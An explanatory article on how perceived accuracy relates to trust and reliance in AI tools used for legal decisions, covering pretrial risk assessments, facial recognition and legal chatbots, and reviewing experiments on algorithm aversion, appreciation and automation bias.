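# Perceived accuracy and trust in AI systems used for legal decisions

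## What perceived accuracy, trust and reliance mean, and how they are measured

Perceived accuracy is how accurate a person believes a system to be. In law, that person may be a judge reading a defendant's risk score, a detective looking at a list of possible facial matches, a lawyer reading a brief drafted by a chatbot, or a litigant who asks a chatbot for help because they cannot afford a lawyer. Researchers want to know whether people who believe a system is accurate also tend to trust it, and whether people who trust it also tend to use it. Evidence from legal settings often fits poorly with the natural assumption that they do. Part of the difficulty is that "accuracy" and "trust" each cover several things, which studies measure differently.

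### The systems and their users

The oldest of these systems are risk assessments, statistical tools that estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *The Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues) traces them to an instrument that helped Illinois decide on parole in the late 1920s. COMPAS, the best known and most disputed modern tool, gives a score from 1 to 10. Judges see such scores when they set bail or sentence defendants, probation officers include them in reports, and lawyers on both sides use them in their arguments. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS at sentencing if the score comes with written warnings. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 11 states, and 178 counties in other states, that use algorithms to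 assess criminal risk.

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database and returns likely matches. Police use it to identify suspects, and a judge may see the result in a warrant application. According to figures cited by Kennedy and colleagues, local agencies in 49 states have access to it, and almost half of the police departments in cities of a million or more people use it regularly. Software that recommends sentence lengths is less common, but the US government has funded research into it for federal cases.

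Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate text. Lawyers and paralegals use them for research and drafting, and people without a lawyer use them for legal advice. Their best-known failure in court is the fabricated citation, which refers to a case or quotation that does not exist.

Interviews that Kennedy and colleagues held before their survey suggested that most legal professionals did not recognise common tools of their trade as algorithms or AI. Respondents may therefore not have these tools in mind when they answer a survey question about "AI".

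### Four kinds of accuracy

"Accuracy" can mean several things even for a single tool, such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). A foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed the PSA in 2013 for decisions about release before trial. A court officer fills in nine facts from the records, including the defendant's age, pending charges, past convictions and past failures to appear. The PSA then produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest.

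Measured accuracy is how often a system is right when someone tests it against known outcomes or checked sources. DeMichele and colleagues did this for the PSA with 164,597 Kentucky cases in which the defendant went free before trial. Failures rose steadily with the score:

| PSA score | Missed court | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 15.1% |
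| 5 | 26.5% | 19.7% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 26.3% |
| All | 14.8% | 10.6% |

Stated accuracy is the figure or description of a tool's accuracy that a user receives. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021), a summary from the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, rates the tool's accuracy from "fair" to "good", depending on the place and the outcome predicted. A judge may have heard only that the tool is "validated".

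Observed accuracy is how accurate a tool appears when a user compares its outputs with actual outcomes. A judge who releases twenty people with the top score for missing court should expect six or seven of them to miss a hearing. Chance alone could easily make it four or nine, so two judges using the same tool could form quite different impressions of it. The tool may also perform differently on the people each judge sees. In Kentucky, it predicted missed hearings less well for Black defendants than for white defendants.

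Perceived accuracy is how accurate a user believes a system to be. That belief can come from a published figure, a case that went badly wrong, or a general opinion of computers. Researchers mostly measure it by asking users. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had laypeople use a risk score to help predict how defendants would behave before trial. They then asked participants to rate the algorithm's accuracy from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Each participant had seen a different set of 40 cases, so the accuracy they observed varied, and Green and Chen could check whether the ratings varied with it.

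Experimenters can also separate the accuracy people are told a model has from the accuracy they see when using it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested whether trust depends on each.

### What an AUC of 0.66 means

Studies of risk assessments usually report measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who failed, for instance by missing court, had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who did not. A tie counts as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

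In Kentucky, the PSA's AUCs were 0.646 for missed court dates, 0.650 for a new arrest and 0.664 for a new violent arrest. The tool that Green and Chen built for their experiment reached 0.66, which they describe as comparable to COMPAS and the PSA. An AUC of about 0.66 is thus typical of pretrial tools in studies from the 2010s, and is roughly a third of the way from chance (0.5) to a perfect score (1.0). The figure has not changed much in later testing. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports AUCs between 0.57 and 0.67 for the PSA in New Mexico's largest county, depending on the outcome and the scale.

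The Kentucky counts show how modest the accuracy is. The failure rates in the table and the number of failures at each score can be used to compare pairs of defendants, one who missed court and one who did not. In about 56 of every 100 pairs, the defendant who missed court had the higher score. The scores tied in 18 pairs, and the defendant who missed court had the lower score in 26. Even at the top score, two defendants in three did not miss court. Of those with the violence flag, 3% were arrested for a violent offence before trial, against 1% of those without it, so the flag is a poor guide to what any one person will do even though it marks a threefold difference in risk.

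An AUC is also easy to mistake for the percentage of correct predictions. Since 85% of the released defendants in Kentucky never missed court, a rule that predicted "will appear" for everybody would be right 85% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it couldn't tell defendants apart. A judge who hears "65%" would be wrong to take it for a failing grade or for the chance that a particular defendant's score is correct.

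Describing accuracy in words does not necessarily help. On the scale that these studies use, an AUC from 0.55 to 0.63 counts as "fair", from 0.64 to 0.70 as "good" and from 0.71 as "excellent". DeMichele and colleagues note that the bands come from an analysis of criminal justice tools, so "good" means good for a tool of this kind. A judge who reads "good predictive validity" in a report has no way to know that. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to grasp but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system.

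### Missing outcomes and contested answers

All these numbers describe defendants whom the courts released. Nobody can know whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court if released. DeMichele and colleagues had to leave out 75,662 Kentucky cases (31.5% of the total) for this reason, and Severson and Ferguson dropped 9,901 cases in which the defendant spent no time in the community before the case ended. Judges presumably saw something worrying in many of those defendants, so accuracy among released defendants may be a poor guide to accuracy among those who stayed in jail.

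The gap also distorts observed accuracy in one direction. A judge who learns only from experience will see the tool's mistakes when low-scoring defendants are released and commit crimes, but will hardly ever see its false alarms, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have caused trouble if released.

The available outcomes are proxies. For the PSA, "new criminal activity" means a new arrest, so a crime that the police never solve counts as a success and the arrest of an innocent person counts as a failure. Scores can also change the outcome they predict. In Bernalillo County, a higher score leads to a recommendation for closer supervision, and that supervision may get the person to court.

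Researchers can mark some legal answers right or wrong, such as whose face is in a photograph or whether a cited case exists. It is harder to mark whether the case supports the lawyer's argument, because competent lawyers may disagree. Sentencing lacks even a proxy for the correct answer, since no later event could settle whether four years is the correct sentence for a burglary. Researchers can compare a recommended sentence with the one that judges passed, but that measures agreement with judges, who differ among themselves. A reversal on appeal shows only that a court with greater authority disagreed.

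Users who cannot check a system's answer may judge it by whether it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin ran three randomised experiments on people with little or no information about a model's performance. Participants' reliance on the model depended partly on how often it matched their answers on tasks they felt sure about. The experiments did not concern law, but if lawyers behave the same way, a research tool that shares a lawyer's mistakes may seem accurate to her.

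### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a rating scale. Reliance, which some studies call behavioural trust, is how far their decisions follow the system's output. People can have one without the other. Kennedy and colleagues found that some legal professionals said they distrusted an algorithm but still followed its advice.

For numerical judgements the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and may then revise:

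weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a lawyer estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending at 40%, sees an algorithm's estimate of 70%, and revises her estimate to 55%. Her weight of advice is |55 − 40| / |70 − 40| = 15/30 = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the algorithm's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

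The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. Green and Chen, who used a similar measure, excluded predictions where the gap was under five percentage points. The formula also ignores direction because it uses absolute values. If the lawyer had reacted against the algorithm and gone down to 25%, the result would still be 0.5. Green and Chen's version doesn't use absolute values, so a move away from the advice gives a negative result. In most of their conditions, they also replaced the participant's own first estimate with the average prediction of other participants who never saw the risk score.

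Several terms describe patterns of reliance. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than human advice that is equally good or worse. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when told that it comes from an algorithm. Neither term implies that the advice was good. Calibrated reliance means relying on a system more where it is right and less where it is wrong, so someone who gives every recommendation a weight of 0.5 is not calibrated. Automation bias means following a machine's output without the checking that the decision calls for.

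Such fine measurement is seldom possible in real courts, because judges do not write down a first estimate before they see the score. Researchers there instead count overrides, which are decisions that depart from the system's recommendation. This is a cruder measure of reliance than it seems, because a judge who releases a defendant as the tool recommends may have intended to release him anyway. In that case, the judge agreed with the tool but did not rely on it.

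Perceived accuracy also needs to be measured separately from trust and reliance, because a change in it may not come with a change in the other two. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) measured how accurate people believed a model was, how often they agreed with it, how often they switched to its answer, and how much they said they trusted it. When the model displayed more confidence in its predictions, people thought it was more accurate, but agreement, switching and self-reported trust did not change significantly.

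### What a correlation between two ratings can show

In many surveys, people rate both a system's accuracy and their trust in it, and the two ratings rise together. Suppose 200 lawyers rate a research tool this way and the correlation is strong. This means that lawyers who give the tool higher accuracy ratings than their colleagues also tend to report more trust in it. Because the correlation compares lawyers with one another, it does not show that any one of them would trust the tool more after reading a better test result. Some lawyers may like technology and rate everything about the tool highly, while others dislike technology and give low ratings. The correlation would then be strong even if no lawyer's trust responded to evidence.

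Asking about perceived accuracy and trust in the same questionnaire tends to raise the correlation between them. Each person answers both questions within a few minutes, in the same mood and on the same scale, and probably wants to sound consistent. Some trust scales also include a statement such as "the system is reliable", which nearly repeats the question about accuracy.

Trust may also affect perceived accuracy. A lawyer who trusts a tool checks it less, finds fewer errors, and concludes that it makes few. People can also cite accuracy to justify trust they already have. The few respondents who told Kennedy and colleagues that they trusted the algorithm mostly explained that algorithms are accurate, although the survey was deliberately worded to avoid mentioning past accuracy. One wrote that they "assume" the algorithm is reasonably objective.

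If an experimenter randomly gives half the participants a high accuracy figure and the other half a low one, a difference in trust between the groups can be attributed to the figure. This doesn't show that the figure affected trust by changing perceived accuracy. In Rechkemmer and Yin's data, the stated figure had a larger effect on self-reported trust (effect size 0.035) than on belief in the model's accuracy (0.016). Both effects are small, and the belief question may be the noisier measure. But the results are also consistent with a stated accuracy raising trust in some other way, for instance because publishing a number makes a developer look more serious.

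## Why believing a system accurate need not lead to relying on it

Several things can stop a judge from relying on a system she believes is more accurate than she is, and some of them are good reasons. The simplest theory of reliance leaves out trust. Under this theory, a user who disagrees with an adviser should follow whichever of them is more likely to be right, so the judge's belief would be reason enough to rely on the system.

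### When judge and system disagree

Suppose a judge must predict whether a defendant will come to court if she releases him. She and an AI system each answer yes or no. She believes that she is right 65% of the time, that the system is right 75% of the time, and that their errors are independent, meaning the system is no more or less likely to be wrong about a defendant when she is wrong about him.

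When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The system is right and the judge wrong in 0.75 × 0.35 = 26.25% of all cases. The judge is right and the system wrong in 0.65 × 0.25 = 16.25%. The system's chance of being right in a disagreement is therefore

0.2625 / (0.2625 + 0.1625) ≈ 0.62

When the judge and the system disagree, the probability that the system is right is lower than 75%, because her disagreement is some evidence against it. The probability is still more than half, so she should follow the system. In this model, she should follow any system she believes is more accurate than she is, however small the difference.

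Independent errors are unrealistic, since a judge and a risk-scoring system use the same criminal record and the same facts may mislead both. Shared errors make the system more likely to be right when the two disagree. If both are wrong in 15% of cases, rather than the 9% or so that independence implies, that likelihood rises to 67%. But the judge's 65% accuracy is only an average, and she may know more than usual about a particular defendant. If she is 80% sure of her answer, the system's chance of being right when it disagrees with her falls to 43%, and she should keep to her own view. She can override the system in this case and still believe it is more accurate overall.

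Fear of blame can also affect whether a judge follows the system. Suppose she faces a penalty of 1 for any error, plus a further 1 if she erred by following the system, perhaps because a newspaper asks why she let a computer decide. If *s* is the system's chance of being right when the two disagree, her average penalty is 2(1 − *s*) for following it and *s* for overriding it, so she follows it only if *s* is above two thirds. To reach that threshold, she must believe the system is at least about 79% accurate, so she will override the 75% system even though she believes it is probably right.

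A judge may instead face extra blame for an error she makes by overriding the system, if people ask why she ignored a warning. She would then follow the system even if she thought it was only 48% accurate, which is worse than a coin toss.

| Where the extra blame falls | Chance of being right that the system needs in a disagreement | Accuracy at which she starts to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 65% |
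| On errors made by following | 67% | 79% |
| On errors made by overriding | 33% | 48% |

This calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how perceived accuracy could rise without affecting behaviour. A judge who fears being blamed for following a system would override it if she believed it was 66% accurate, and would still override it after a study convinced her it was 78% accurate. The calculation does not show that real judges reason this way.

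### Algorithm aversion

People also give up accuracy when the only consequence is that they earn less money. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own or the model's predictions would set their bonus, which was a dollar for each of ten predictions within 5 percentiles of the truth.

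The model's predictions would have earned participants an average of $1.78, against $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. Participants who saw both sets of results believed that the model came within 5 percentiles 37% of the time and that they did so 32% of the time, but most still chose their own predictions. They gave these estimates after choosing, so a wish to look consistent should have led them to rate their own predictions as more accurate. The bonuses also imply that the model came that close only about 18% of the time, so these participants thought it about twice as accurate as it was and still relied on it too little.

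Group averages don't show whether the people who rated the model higher were the ones who chose it. In a later study, 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Well over a third of the people who held this belief therefore bet on themselves.

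Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by arguing that people who see errors lose confidence in a model more readily than in themselves. In the MBA study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. People who had seen only their own results were hardly less confident in themselves than the control group was, although they made larger errors than the model. People who were equally confident in both mostly chose their own predictions. When an easier payment rule made participants more confident in their own predictions, they chose the model less often, although their confidence in it had not changed.

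### Algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off. In their revised guesses, participants gave it a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected people to prefer the human advice. The preference for algorithms is only relative, though, since even 0.45 is a low weight for an almost perfect answer.

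Another of their experiments reused the airline task without showing anyone how the algorithm had performed. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while in the other, 66% chose it over their own. Reliance differed by 22 percentage points even though confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in the two groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5).

The preference for algorithmic advice was weaker among experts. Seventy US national security professionals who forecast events such as the start of Brexit gave little weight to advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people. When given algorithmic advice, they forecast less accurately than laypeople did. Judges may also discount advice, since Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced attorneys gave it less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts.

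The two sets of findings seem compatible, because participants in the aversion experiments also preferred the model or were roughly indifferent before they saw any errors. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found both tendencies in one task. Participants estimated the size of a crowd in a photograph and gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to the same advice labelled as the average guess of 5,000 people. In an experiment where half the advice was double the true number, bad advice lowered the weight by 0.11 for the crowd and by just over 0.14 for the algorithm. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it fits the idea that people favour algorithms at first and forgive their errors less.

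### Automation bias

The theory of automation bias grew out of research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment, and it concerns attention more than preference. People who work with a system that is usually right stop making the checks that would catch its errors. This can lead to errors of commission, such as a detective arresting the top facial recognition match despite a good alibi, or errors of omission, such as a lawyer missing an overruling case because her research tool did not flag it.

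Perceived accuracy is part of the reason people don't check a system's output. A lawyer who believes that one citation in a hundred is false expects to check a hundred to find it, and may decide that her time is better spent elsewhere. Habit and workload can also lead someone to skip the checks, even if they have no opinion of the system or a low one. Kennedy and colleagues note that trust in autopilots and factory robots tends to build with use, sometimes to the point of overtrust. They also suggest that court rulings such as *Loomis* may persuade judges that a tool is reliable, which would give its users a reason to skip the checks before they had used it.

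The theories conflict over how experience with a system affects reliance on it. Algorithm aversion predicts that reliance will fall once users see errors, and a pretrial tool with an AUC of 0.66 will make many, whereas automation bias predicts that reliance will grow as users handle more cases without incident. Which happens probably depends on whether users learn of the errors. A judge may well hear that a defendant she released on a low risk score was arrested again, but a lawyer who files a brief without checking the AI's work won't learn of an error unless someone else finds it.

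The two accounts also differ on expertise. The national security experiment suggests that experienced professionals will discount advice. According to the theory of automation bias, long experience with a dependable system leads people to neglect checking it, so professionals are susceptible too. Both accounts imply that a more accurate system should attract more reliance, but automation bias implies that users will also miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

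### Do high stakes weaken the link?

The blame calculation does not predict that people will hesitate more to act on a system's accuracy when somebody's liberty depends on it, though such hesitation seems natural. If blame and harm both become ten times larger, the thresholds stay the same. They move only if blame and harm grow at different rates. For the judge who fears blame for following the system, if the harm of an error rises tenfold and the blame stays the same, the threshold falls from 79% to 67%, which brings her closer to following accuracy alone. If the blame triples and the harm stays the same, the threshold rises from 79% to 88%.

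Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, compared cases with different stakes. Each of 1,710 Americans read about one decision that went against a man: an arbitrator refused him a refund on a $2,500 camera, a court denied him bail, or he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some readers were told that a human made the decision, and others that an algorithm did. On average, readers rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale, and this gap did not differ significantly between the three cases.

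The comparison between AI sentencing and AI refunds concerned procedural fairness, so it does not show that Americans trust the two about equally. Participants did answer a question about trust, but it was about legal authorities in general and came before the story. They also estimated how often the decision-maker was correct, but they had no decision of their own to make, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

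The absence of a significant difference does not establish that the gaps were equal. The estimated gap was 0.20 points wider for sentencing than for refunds, with a p-value of 0.38. That implies a margin of error of about 0.45 points either way, so the sentencing gap could be more than twice the size of the refund gap. The task also changed along with the stakes. The refund depended on whether a lens had a smudge, bail on a prediction, and the sentence partly on moral blame. Chen and colleagues had thought it plausible that both differences would make AI seem fairer for refunds.

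Serious cases are often hard ones, so the effect of difficulty could also be confused with the effect of the stakes. Bogert and colleagues found that the extra weight people gave to algorithmic advice grew by about 0.04 when the crowd was harder to count. If that carried over to court, difficulty would tend to increase reliance in serious cases, whatever effect the stakes had.

These experiments therefore give little support to the claim that high stakes weaken the link between perceived accuracy and reliance, but they do not refute it. A proper test would keep the defendant and the score the same, vary only whether a mistake means a night or a year in jail, and measure perceived accuracy and reliance separately.

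### Good reasons not to follow accurate advice

A judge may override a system that she believes is more accurate than she is to protect herself or by mistake, but she may also be right to do so. A court can jail people who never agreed to its methods. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) point out in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that citizens often cannot opt out of a public service that uses AI, and that coercive public authority requires justification. The fact that a system is usually right may be only part of that justification.

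Fairness is one reason a judge might not rely on a system she believes is accurate. A system may be more accurate than the judge on average and still do worse for one group. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, predicted missed hearings less well for Black defendants in Kentucky. A judge might give the score less weight in those cases, but whether that is fairer depends on her own errors, which are harder to audit. Chen and colleagues quote legal scholars who argue that judicial discretion has itself done serious damage and that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect.

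The right to be heard is a different kind of reason not to rely on a score, even one believed to be accurate. If a judge has resolved to follow the score, nothing the defendant says at the hearing can change the outcome. The judge then loses information, because the score may count only a missed court date when the defendant could explain that he was in hospital. Research on procedural justice, which Chen and colleagues review, also finds that people value a hearing even when it has little influence on the decision, because it acknowledges them as members of the community with a point of view. Participants in the John Smith experiment rated the algorithm's procedure less fair than the human's, even though they had read that both were highly accurate. Such ratings do not establish what people are owed, but a court has some reason to care whether the losing side accepts its rulings.

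Judges must also give reasons, so that the losing party knows what to contest and a higher court can review the decision. A judge who says only that a system is right three times in four has explained why he believed its prediction, but has said nothing about the defendant that the defendant could dispute. The problem is worse when the developer keeps its method secret. *Loomis* allowed this secrecy, and according to Kennedy and colleagues, many legal professionals criticised it. A tool that scores nine known facts is much easier to defend on this point than one whose workings nobody can trace. Human judges are not always candid about their reasoning either, so a system's explanations should be compared with the reasons judges actually give.

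Sentencing also involves more than prediction, so even a perfect forecast of reoffending would not settle how much punishment a past act deserves.

Setting accurate advice aside leads to more errors. In the example at the start, a judge who always keeps to her own answer makes 35 errors in a hundred cases, while the system would make 25. Each of the ten extra errors means a defendant jailed needlessly or someone harmed by a person she released. The right to a hearing and the duty to give reasons do not require her to reject the system's advice every time, since she can listen to the defendant, reach a view that she can explain, and find that it agrees with the score. They are reasons against following a system automatically, not against using it at all. They also make overrides hard to interpret, because a judge may depart from a score due to algorithm aversion, fear of blame, or something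 the defendant said at the hearing.

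## Experiments in which laypeople are told, shown or asked how accurate a system is

A judge who wants to follow the answer more likely to be right, her own or the system's, needs to know how accurate she and the system are. Experimenters can tell people how accurate a system is, show them its correct and incorrect answers, or leave them to work out its accuracy, and then measure the effect on trust and reliance. The main experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2022 and used laypeople, mostly online workers and students, with systems that gave a yes-or-no answer or a simple score. The results apply to judges only with caution, and with even more caution to people using chatbots.

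### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

The most thorough comparison, in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, used a task unrelated to law. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Halfway through, they saw how often they and the model had been right.

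In the first experiment, with 1,994 participants, some people received no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on other data. The figures were true because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions for these 40 dates. Before the feedback screen, the stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Once everyone had learned that the model was right 80% of the time, the figure explained 1.4%. The share of variation in self-reported trust that it explained also fell, from 4.9% to 0.8%, but people gave both ratings at the end, so they rated their earlier trust from memory.

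The main difference was between people who had read that the system was 90% or 95% accurate and everyone else. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, but that is weak evidence of how people would respond to stakes as high as a court's.

Another experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. People who had read the higher figure continued to follow the model more if the feedback screen showed that it had been right every time, but the difference disappeared if the screen showed 55%. In a third experiment, 1,042 people read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate and then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% right. Everyone received the same predictions in the second half, and those who had seen a better record followed them more, whichever figure they had read. With this wider gap between the stated figures, the higher one had some effect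 even after a poor record.

Participants seemed to trust the model more when it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. This is close to how people should behave under the simplest theory of reliance. But the feedback screen showed participants their own score next to the model's, and judges have no screen that compares their accuracy with that of a risk score.

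Yin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment closer to law, in which people chose between pairs of invented models for predicting reoffending. Stated accuracy was among the features that mattered most, along with who had made the model and how much data it had learned from. The participants did not use the models, so the experiment measured preference rather than reliance. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested accuracy information in a legal task, alongside the warnings that Wisconsin requires.

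Merely stating an accuracy figure may also raise trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. They trusted its predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% was no better than chance. Restating the 50% as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. In Yin and colleagues' study, by contrast, people told that the model was 60% or 70% accurate did not follow it significantly more than people given no figure.

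Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, gave 175 adults a system's recommendations for two tasks, comparing crowds and identifying similar-looking animals. Four types of information about the system all increased trust in its recommendations. Participants also followed wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right by themselves, even when the information showed that the system was not confident. If disclosure works like this in court, a report that describes a tool's limits could make readers trust the tool more.

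### A face-matching algorithm with an invented accuracy

Facial recognition is a more relevant test because police officers have to decide whether a suggested match is right. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) showed people from the Washington area 12 pairs of photographs, with a digital mask over one face in each pair. An algorithm's decision, "same person" or "different people", appeared next to each pair. Participants rated how sure they were that the faces matched.

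The main study had 497 participants. One group read that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and another that it was right 95% of the time, and the figure stayed on the screen throughout. Both figures were false, because the researchers had assigned the algorithm's verdicts at random so that half were right. A control group judged unmasked faces without an algorithm.

At the start, 69% of people in both algorithm groups said they would trust an algorithm to identify someone. By the end, this had fallen to 53% in the 95%-accuracy group and 45% in the 65%-accuracy group, although nobody had learned whether any answer was correct. Part of the fall may have been unrelated to the algorithm, since the control group's trust in a person's judgement also fell, from 77% to 68%.

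Perceived accuracy did not fall along with trust. When Barragan and colleagues later asked participants how accurate the algorithm had been, most gave answers consistent with the figure they had read. Many people in the 95% group therefore seem to have believed the algorithm was highly accurate while no longer being willing to trust it. The researchers suggest that people came to think it less accurate by comparing its verdicts with their own impressions, but the accuracy estimates fit that explanation poorly. Perhaps participants just repeated the number shown beside every pair.

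The algorithm influenced decisions in both groups, and somewhat more in the 95% group, though the difference in how far it moved people's ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). In an earlier study of 50 people who saw masked faces and verdicts but no accuracy figure, its influence had been larger still. Barragan and colleagues conclude that reviewers should know that algorithms make errors. That is sensible advice, but their results for pairs that showed different people, where a mistake could put an innocent person under suspicion, are less encouraging:

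| What reviewers read about accuracy | Wrongly saw a match when the algorithm said "different people" | Wrongly saw a match when the algorithm said "same person" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 33% |
| 95% accurate | 21% | 32% |
| 65% accurate | 24% | 29% |

The gap between the columns is smaller for people who were given an accuracy figure, so the algorithm influenced them less. But most of the change is in the first column, where people overruled the algorithm when it was right. When it wrongly reported a match, reviewers who knew about its supposed errors agreed with it nearly as often as those who didn't. The first row comes from a separate and much smaller study, so the comparison is rough.

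The table also shows that people relied little on an algorithm they said was accurate. Someone who believes that an algorithm is right 95% of the time, and that its errors are independent of hers, should accept its answer unless she is more than 95% sure of her own. Yet a false report of a match from the "95%" algorithm raised the rate of wrong matches by only 11 percentage points. This reluctance did no harm here because the algorithm's verdicts were random. Real algorithms are far more accurate, so the same reluctance would lead people to make avoidable errors.

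### Working out the accuracy of a risk score

Green and Chen tested whether people can judge a pretrial tool's accuracy for themselves. The pretrial part of their 2019 experiment had 1,156 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant read short profiles of 40 defendants, drawn from a set of 300 real defendants whom courts had released, and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. The tool had an AUC of 0.66 and used five facts about each defendant. The profiles gave those facts plus race and gender, which a judge would see.

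Chance decided which of six conditions a participant worked under:

- Baseline: the profile alone, without the tool.
- Prediction: the profile and the tool's estimate.
- Default: the same, with the tool's estimate already filled in as the answer.
- Update: a first estimate without the tool, then a second one with it.
- Explanation: the tool's estimate and the facts that had raised or lowered it.
- Feedback: the tool's estimate and, after each answer, what the defendant had actually done.

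Pay depended on a Brier score, calculated as 1 − (prediction − outcome)². The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1. Under this rule, people maximize their expected pay by giving their honest estimate.

Green and Chen measured reliance with their version of the weight of advice, which they call influence. It is 0 if a participant kept to the unaided estimate and 1 if the participant adopted the tool's estimate. The unaided estimate is the participant's own first answer in the Update condition and the Baseline group's average otherwise.

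The tool improved participants' scores slightly. The average score was 0.750 in the Baseline condition, 0.774 with the tool's estimate and 0.782 in the Update condition, while the tool alone scored 0.803. About 32% of the 300 defendants missed court or were arrested, so someone who ignored the profiles and answered "30%" every time would have averaged 0.781, which matches or beats most participants' scores.

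Participants also could not tell how well they or the tool had done. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 3.1 both for confidence in their own decisions and for the tool's accuracy. For each condition that included the tool, Green and Chen tested whether a person's confidence rose with her own score, whether her rating of the tool rose with its score on her 40 defendants, and whether the tool had more influence on the cases where its estimate proved better.

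| Condition (pretrial) | Confidence and own score | Rating of the tool and its score | Influence and the tool's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No relationship | No relationship | Negative |
| Default | No relationship | No relationship | No relationship |
| Update | No relationship | Negative | No relationship |
| Explanation | No relationship | No relationship | Negative |
| Feedback | No relationship | No relationship | Negative |

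All the significant relationships between the tool's accuracy and people's ratings of it or reliance on it were negative. In the Update condition, people for whom the tool had done better rated it as less accurate. In three conditions, people relied on it less where it was more accurate. A parallel experiment, in which 732 people predicted loan defaults, gave similar results, except that people who saw explanations relied more on the loan tool where it was more accurate. The abstract's claim that reliance did not track accuracy under any condition therefore slightly overstates the results.

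These tests were hard to pass. Only the Feedback group learned what the defendants had done, so the other participants had to judge the tool's accuracy without seeing any outcomes. There was also little variation in the tool's accuracy to detect. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) used the same tool and defendants with 50 cases per person, and the margin of error on the tool's average score implied a standard deviation between participants of only about 0.02. The spread was probably similar in Green and Chen's experiment, which had 40 cases per person. The third test was even harder, because participants could pass it only by sensing which of the tool's estimates would prove accurate, and they had hardly any information that the tool lacked.

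Nobody in the experiment saw a bad tool, so the results don't show whether people can tell a good tool from a bad one. They do give reason to doubt that judges will catch individual errors in risk scores, as they are expected to do under *Loomis* by using discretion with each defendant. Judges have more experience than Mechanical Turk workers and see more information than a short profile, but they have no better way of learning which scores were wrong.

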